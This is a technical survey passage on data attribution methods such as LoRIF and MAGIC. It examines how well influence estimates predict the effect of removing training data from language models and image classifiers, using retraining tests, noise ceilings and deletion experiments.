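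Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used paired seeds to test single removals with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and picked 50 of them at random before computing any estimates. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs.

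Runs with the same seed had the same initial parameters and the same order of examples. Removing a sequence shrank its batch from eight sequences to seven and left the other batches unchanged. Li and colleagues also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and made the computations deterministic.

They tested two methods that estimate influence from compressed gradients. Their own method, LoRIF, compresses the stored gradients further than the older LoGRA, so it can keep more dimensions. For each of 487 queries, they computed the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the measured effects of the 50 removals.

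| Method | Average Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

The removals were random, so these correlations weren't raised by selecting examples with large estimates, as those in the 2017 MNIST tests were. They show that the estimates contain information about ordinary single examples in a language model. LoRIF also had a higher LDS than LoGRA on the full dataset (0.343 against 0.312), measured with 100 random halves and five seeds each.

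The intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. Li and colleagues computed them by resampling the queries but kept the same 50 removals and 50 seeds. The intervals therefore don't allow for the possibility that a different choice of 50 sequences would change the results for all 487 queries together. For a single query, Fisher's interval for a correlation of 0.40 from 50 removals would run from 0.14 to 0.61.

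Each estimate is also an average over the 50 models trained on all the data, and these models share seeds with the retrained ones. The test therefore shows how well the estimates predict the average effect over those seeds. Estimates from models with other seeds might agree somewhat less well with the retraining results.

### When a low correlation is close to the maximum

Whether a correlation of 0.40 is low depends on how much noise remains in the measured effects. A tester can gauge that noise by measuring the effects twice.

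In *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) studied losses that are not a sum over training examples, because each term involves several examples at once. Their estimate replaces the gradient of one example's loss with the difference between the gradients of the whole loss with and without that example. For each of several models, they carried out all the leave-one-out retrainings twice with different seeds, and correlated the two sets of results with each other.

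| Model and data | Estimate and retraining | Two sets of retrainings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Neural version of Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Node embeddings, karate club | 0.407 | 0.419 |
| Ranking model, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 |
| Ranking model, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 |

Cox regression predicts how long patients survive. The node embeddings represent the 34 members of a karate club as points, based on random walks through their friendship network. The walks differ from run to run, so removing the same member in two separate runs gives quite different results.

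The estimates' Pearson correlation of 0.407 with the retraining results is low, but it doesn't show that the estimates failed, because a second set of retrainings had a correlation of only 0.419 with the first. For the ranking models, the estimates have much higher correlations, but the two sets of retrainings agree almost perfectly, so the shortfall from 1 comes from real errors in the estimates rather than noise.

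Deng and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of retrainings as a reference upper limit, but an estimate can exceed it because both sets contain noise. If the sets are independent and equally noisy, their correlation is 1/(1 + λ), whereas a perfect, noise-free estimate would reach the square root of that, 1/√(1 + λ). For the node embeddings, this raises the limit from 0.419 to 0.65. For the neural version of Cox regression, it raises the limit from 0.219 to 0.47, which explains how the estimate could exceed the reference.

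How well the karate club estimates match the average effects therefore depends on how noisy the estimates are. If they contain no noise, their true correlation with the average effects is 0.407/0.65 = 0.63. If they are as noisy as a set of retrainings, the correlation is 0.407/0.419 = 0.97 after correcting for noise in both the estimates and the retrainings.

The test of GPT-2 small has no such reference, but Li and colleagues could compute one without further training by averaging the effects over 25 of the seeds, averaging them over the other 25, and correlating the two sets of averages. If that correlation were 0.5, λ would be 25, the limit for all 50 seeds would be about 0.82, and the observed 0.40 would correspond to roughly 0.49 without noise. If it were 0.95, the limit would be about 0.99 and almost none of the shortfall would be due to noise.

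### An average over runs is not one model

The noise-corrected score measures how well the estimates predict the average result of many training runs, but most people who remove data retrain only once. On CIFAR-10, estimates with a corrected r of 0.80 would have a correlation of only 0.80 × 0.475 = 0.38 with the results of single runs. Someone who uses the estimates to choose between two versions of a training set could easily find that the version predicted to be better gives the worse model.

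Influence estimates also vary between training runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of just two images of the digit 1 between runs. One image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. A published correlation may come from estimates averaged over ten or more models, while a user typically has only one model.

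Averaging over runs can also hide effects on the variation between them. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also ranked random subsets by their effect on the average and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8 per cent of their subsets on the concrete data and 11 per cent on MNIST. The ordinary LDS tests only the ranking by effect on the average, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the score that compare whole distributions of outputs.

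Panda and colleagues give an example in which the average effect doesn't show which of two data points to remove. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 percentage point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. Someone who retrains once does better to remove the first, because removing the second will probably make no difference, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best one gains more from removing the second.

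## Small language models: near-perfect agreement within one training run

A company with a trained model may want to know how that particular model would have turned out without certain documents. An average over many seeds doesn't answer this. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the final loss on a query depends only on the weight given to each training example. Retraining with some of those weights set to zero then gives the same loss every time.

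### Going back through every training step

Their method, also called MAGIC, calculates the exact derivative of the final query loss with respect to each example's weight. Schioppa and colleagues' step-by-step calculation follows an example's effect forwards through training, so it needs a separate pass for every example. MAGIC works backwards, so one pass covers all the examples, but only for one query.

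For plain gradient descent, let q be the gradient of the query loss at the final parameters. Starting with the last training step, the method repeats two calculations:

score of example i at this step = −η qᵀgᵢ

new q = (I − ηH) q

Here η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The new q measures how sensitive the final query loss is to a small change in the parameters just before that step. An example's score is the total over all the steps that used it. The predicted effect of removing the example is minus its score. The estimates are additive, so the prediction for removing a set is minus the sum of its examples' scores.

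For example, a model with one parameter θ, which starts at 0, trains on the loss ½(θ − target)² with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step trains on example A, with target 2, and moves θ to 1. The second trains on example B, with target 4, and moves θ to 2.5. The query has target 3, so q starts at −0.5. B's score is −0.5 × (−0.5) × (−3) = −0.75. Going back through the second step halves q to −0.25, so A's score is −0.5 × (−0.25) × (−2) = −0.25.

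| Removed | Predicted change in query loss | Change after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 4.375 |

The derivatives are exact, so all the errors come from extrapolating to full removal. For A or B alone, the error comes entirely from the curvature of the query loss. Removing both adds a second error, because the predicted changes in θ, −0.5 and −1.5, add up to −2, but θ falls by 2.5. Without A, the second step starts at 0, where B raises θ by 2 instead of 1.5. In a network, the Hessian also changes with the parameters, which adds further errors. The errors are large here because the two examples are all the training data. Removing 1% of a large dataset is a much smaller change.

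### How this differs from an influence function at the final parameters

An ordinary influence function uses only the gradients and the Hessian at the final parameters. Two examples with the same gradient there get the same estimate, even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. MAGIC uses the Hessian of each training step, without inverting it. It also accounts for the optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the data, and doesn't assume that training converged.

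MAGIC needs access to the whole training run. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that for models such as Llama, for which only the final parameters are public, this limits its use to fine-tuning that the user does. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) that saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This works because training is deterministic.

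Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, while two common alternatives, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate inverse Hessian), took 20 to 100 times as long. The advantage disappears with many queries, because TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of queries and approximately reconstructing the individual scores.

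### The first retraining tests

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets containing 1% of the training data. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best alternative reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and on Gemma-2B the alternatives did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also roughly the right size, whereas those of the other methods had to be rescaled to be plotted alongside the measured losses.

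Quirke and colleagues wrote their own implementation and repeated the third of the original tests, in which GPT-2 is fine-tuned on WikiText. They used 400 retrained models and 50 queries.

| Method | Spearman (LDS) | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE, which treats curvature and gradients as constant within a few segments of training | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
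| TrackStar, an influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

Part of the gap may come from what is being predicted and not from the quality of the estimates. An estimate of the average effect over seeds can't predict what is specific to one run. Vary and colleagues measured this noise on CIFAR-10. At that noise level, and if the effects of removing single points add up, even a perfect estimate of the average effects of removing random sets of 1% of the training data would have an r of only about 0.11 with single runs that each had their own seed. Ilyas and Engstrom's runs shared a seed, so the limit for their test may be higher.

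MAGIC's scores fell as it removed more data, up to 20%. MAGIC attributes this to curvature, which makes the straight-line prediction less accurate further from the full dataset. An error that scales every prediction by the same factor, as it does for the sample mean, wouldn't lower a rank correlation, so in these networks the relative error must differ between sets of the same size.

The method also depends on how the model is trained. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training routines, the results were often infinite. They therefore measure how quickly the derivative changes when the training setup changes a little, using three training runs:

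|f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h²

where f is the model's final output, z the setup, v the direction of the change and h a small step. They then modify the training routine until this number is low. With Adam, for instance, each update is divided by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is unbounded near zero, so they add a small constant under the root. The near-perfect scores apply to training routines with such adjustments, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a suitable one can take work.

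### The wrong optimiser, the learning rate and the steps that remain

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors of related methods that also follow the training steps but approximate the calculation. It distinguishes errors caused by a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, approximations in the algorithm, and hardware effects such as rounding. The hardware errors were relatively small.

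The largest mismatch was that most existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while people usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and squared gradients. Removing an example changes both averages and so affects later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks these changes. To test it, they removed single random examples from one update, left the rest of training as it was, and computed the Spearman correlation between the actual and estimated effects.

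| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
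| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The older formula did better when the MNIST networks were trained with plain gradient descent instead, so a formula's performance depends on how well it matches the optimiser.

With the right optimiser, nearly all the remaining error in the fully connected network came from the estimated parameter change, not from the curvature of the query loss. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after an example was removed. For examples removed very close to the end of training, the estimates ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

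Their derivation suggests why. At each step, the straight-line approximation adds an error roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square of the disturbance the removal has caused so far. Doubling the disturbance doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the new error, and the errors accumulate until training ends. A formula based on this predicts the relative size of each example's error without any retraining, and its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking by actual error. A tester could use it to find the estimates most likely to be wrong.

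Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line approximation, but their method also replaces each step's Hessian with an average of products of gradients. For the language models, the method uses only small random samples of the parameters too. A wrong Hessian would produce the same pattern of error, because it enters through the factor I − ηH and so matters less when η is small and few steps remain. Quirke and colleagues' exact derivatives reached 0.98 on GPT-2, although the learning rate peaked at 0.0008, higher than any in the GPT-2 rows above. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two tests removed different things, but the low correlations in the table don't show how inaccurate an exact derivative would be.

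### Attributing 100 steps at a time

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on models that were learning a skill from nothing. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

- worked examples, which set out a problem and its solution in the format of the final test
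- primitive facts, which are separate sums such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe a calculation in words
- code traces, which write it as lines of a program.

The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never addition followed by multiplication. The test had 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The 152M model solved all 200 after a third of its training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

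For the main test, Lee and colleagues took four saved checkpoints of the 152M model. They trained each one for 100 more steps, making two passes over 25,600 blocks of 512 tokens that the model had not yet seen. They used MAGIC on these 100 steps only. They then removed a random 1% of the blocks, went back to the same checkpoint and retrained in the same order. They did this for 48 different sets of removed blocks. The queries were eight held-out problems.

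| Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS | Range over the eight queries | Typical change in loss from a removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.991 | 0.980 to 0.995 | 0.00027 |
| 17 | 0.863 | 0.777 to 0.960 | 0.00023 |
| 89 | 0.992 | 0.983 to 0.996 | 0.00008 |
| 174 | 0.991 | 0.985 to 0.994 | 0.000006 |

With 48 sets, the 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation is 0.77 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.863 and 0.984 to 0.995 for the correlation of 0.991, so the lower correlation in the second window is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of sets didn't inflate these correlations, because all the sets were random and the same size.

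The standard deviation of the measured changes (last column) fell by a factor of 44 from the first window to the last, but the LDS barely differed. Changes this small are measurable only because the retraining is deterministic. Lee and colleagues standardised the predicted and measured changes for each query before plotting them, so their plots don't show whether the predictions had the right size.

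They also tried an estimate that needs much less compute, the dot product of each block's gradient with the query gradient at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the 152M windows, and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four 86M windows. Yet its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so someone who judged the estimates by reading the top-ranked blocks would probably have accepted them.

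### Longer windows and the full run

The 86M model shows how quickly the agreement can disappear.

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Every test removed 1% of the blocks in its window, so the share removed can't explain the decline. With 256 blocks per step, the longer windows did worse, which fits Deng and colleagues' explanation that errors accumulate. Across all the tests on the 86M model, however, the number of steps varied together with the batch size. A window of 100 steps with 512 blocks each would have helped to separate their effects, but Lee and colleagues ran that combination only on the 152M model. They don't name either factor as the main cause.

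Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 model trained for 12 epochs of 50 steps, and MAGIC reached 0.96 over that complete 600-step run. A few hundred steps is therefore not a general limit. How far a prediction holds depends on the model and the training routine, so it has to be tested for each.

Lee and colleagues also tried to attribute the 86M model's whole run of 30,518 steps. The sensitivity q grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards. This growth multiplies q by about 1.6 over 100 steps, but after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps it multiplies q by more than 10³⁸, about the largest number that single precision can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite one was 5.5 × 10³⁰.

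No removal could change the loss by nearly that much. Even an exact derivative would describe only changes in weight too small to be useful, because an actual removal soon goes beyond the range where the linear approximation holds.

Clipping q during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives. Their LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for the other, each from only 12 sets. If we treat 0.217 as a simple correlation, its approximate 95% interval is −0.41 to 0.70. Combining the two seeds in the same way gives −0.26 to 0.58. The clipped scores are therefore clearly worse than those of the short windows, but the test can't show whether they are useless or moderately good.

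A larger constant under Adam's square root might have kept q from growing, but at 0.0001 or above the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 for the ordinary routine. With no constant, the scores were infinite even over a short window. No setting that Lee and colleagues tried both allowed the model to learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

### The same blocks in another run

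Rankings of how much each block helped were almost uncorrelated between runs. Lee and colleagues compared four 86M windows that used the same blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or the constant under the square root. The Spearman correlations between their block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between different seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

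This also limits how well one run's scores can predict retraining in another. Chen and colleagues note that summing over random sets of examples does not change the Pearson correlation between two lists of scores. If one run's scores correlate at 0.04 with a second run's, and the second run's scores match its retraining results almost perfectly, the first run's scores will correlate at only about 0.04 with those results.

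Both findings can be true because the effects within a run are real but mostly specific to that run. A block's effect depends on the state of the model when it trains on the block and on all later training, and a new seed or batch size changes both.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores over seeds to predict the average effect. Suppose any two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.04 because 4% of their variance is common to all runs. One run's scores then have a correlation of 0.20 with the average effects. Averaging 25 runs raises this to 0.71, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.90. Each run requires its own training and backward pass. If the agreement between seeds is zero, averaging won't help.

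Researchers can therefore use the block scores to study why a particular model behaves as it does, within a window that retraining has confirmed, but they can't use a ranking from just one training run to choose data for the next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares authors with the arithmetic study, suggests looking for properties of influential data instead and testing these on new data.

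### Families in the tails, and families deleted

Lee and colleagues divided each family's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks by its share of the window, and did the same for the most harmful 5%. In the second 152M window, worked examples were 2.64 times as common among the most helpful blocks as in the whole window, and web text was 0.16 times as common. Similar patterns appeared across seeds, optimisers and batch sizes, although the individual blocks in the top 5% changed. These patterns weakened once the model had nearly mastered the task.

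But the families common among the most helpful blocks were just as common among the most harmful ones. Scores within each family varied widely in both directions, and each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows. Only how strongly a family's blocks move the loss carries over from one window to another.

Lee and colleagues tested which families the model needed by deleting data from one family at a time and training on the rest. Each deletion removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, which was either a whole arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text. Training started from the second checkpoint and ran for eight epochs, with three seeds per deletion.

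| Deleted blocks | Problems solved, out of 200 | Frequency in the helpful 5% | Frequency in the harmful 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – | – |

Ranking the four arithmetic families by how much their deletion hurt performance gives the same order as ranking them by how often they appear in the helpful tail, a rank correlation of 1. A random ordering of four families would match one time in 24. The order of code traces and verbal procedures is also uncertain, because the effect of deleting either one doesn't differ significantly from that of random deletion. Ranking the families by their frequency in the harmful tail gives the same order too, so the match can't show that MAGIC's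 scores separate helpful families from harmful ones.

An LDS of 0.86 for random 1% removals is no evidence that summed scores would have predicted the fall from 148 to 0. Removing a random 1% takes a few blocks from every family and leaves similar blocks in the training data. Deleting worked examples removes 12.5% of the data, all of one kind, and leaves nothing in the same format. Duplicates in least squares cause the same problem. The deletion runs also lasted eight epochs instead of two, and their outcome was the number of problems solved, whereas the outcome for the windows was a small change in loss.

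The fall could mean that the models lost the arithmetic or only the test's format, which the worked examples share. Format clearly affects these models' performance. On another set of problems, they solved up to 99% when the notation resembled their training data, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Primitive facts have neither the test's format nor chained operations, so the drop in performance from deleting them is better evidence about arithmetic.

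However, the comparison with random deletion is slightly uneven, because deleting an arithmetic family lowers the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 42.9%, while deleting web text raises it to 57.1%. This could account for some of the 22 problems lost without primitive facts and for the 15 gained without web text. Comparing the arithmetic families with one another avoids this imbalance. Deleting primitive facts led to 13 more lost problems than deleting code traces and about 18 more than deleting verbal procedures.
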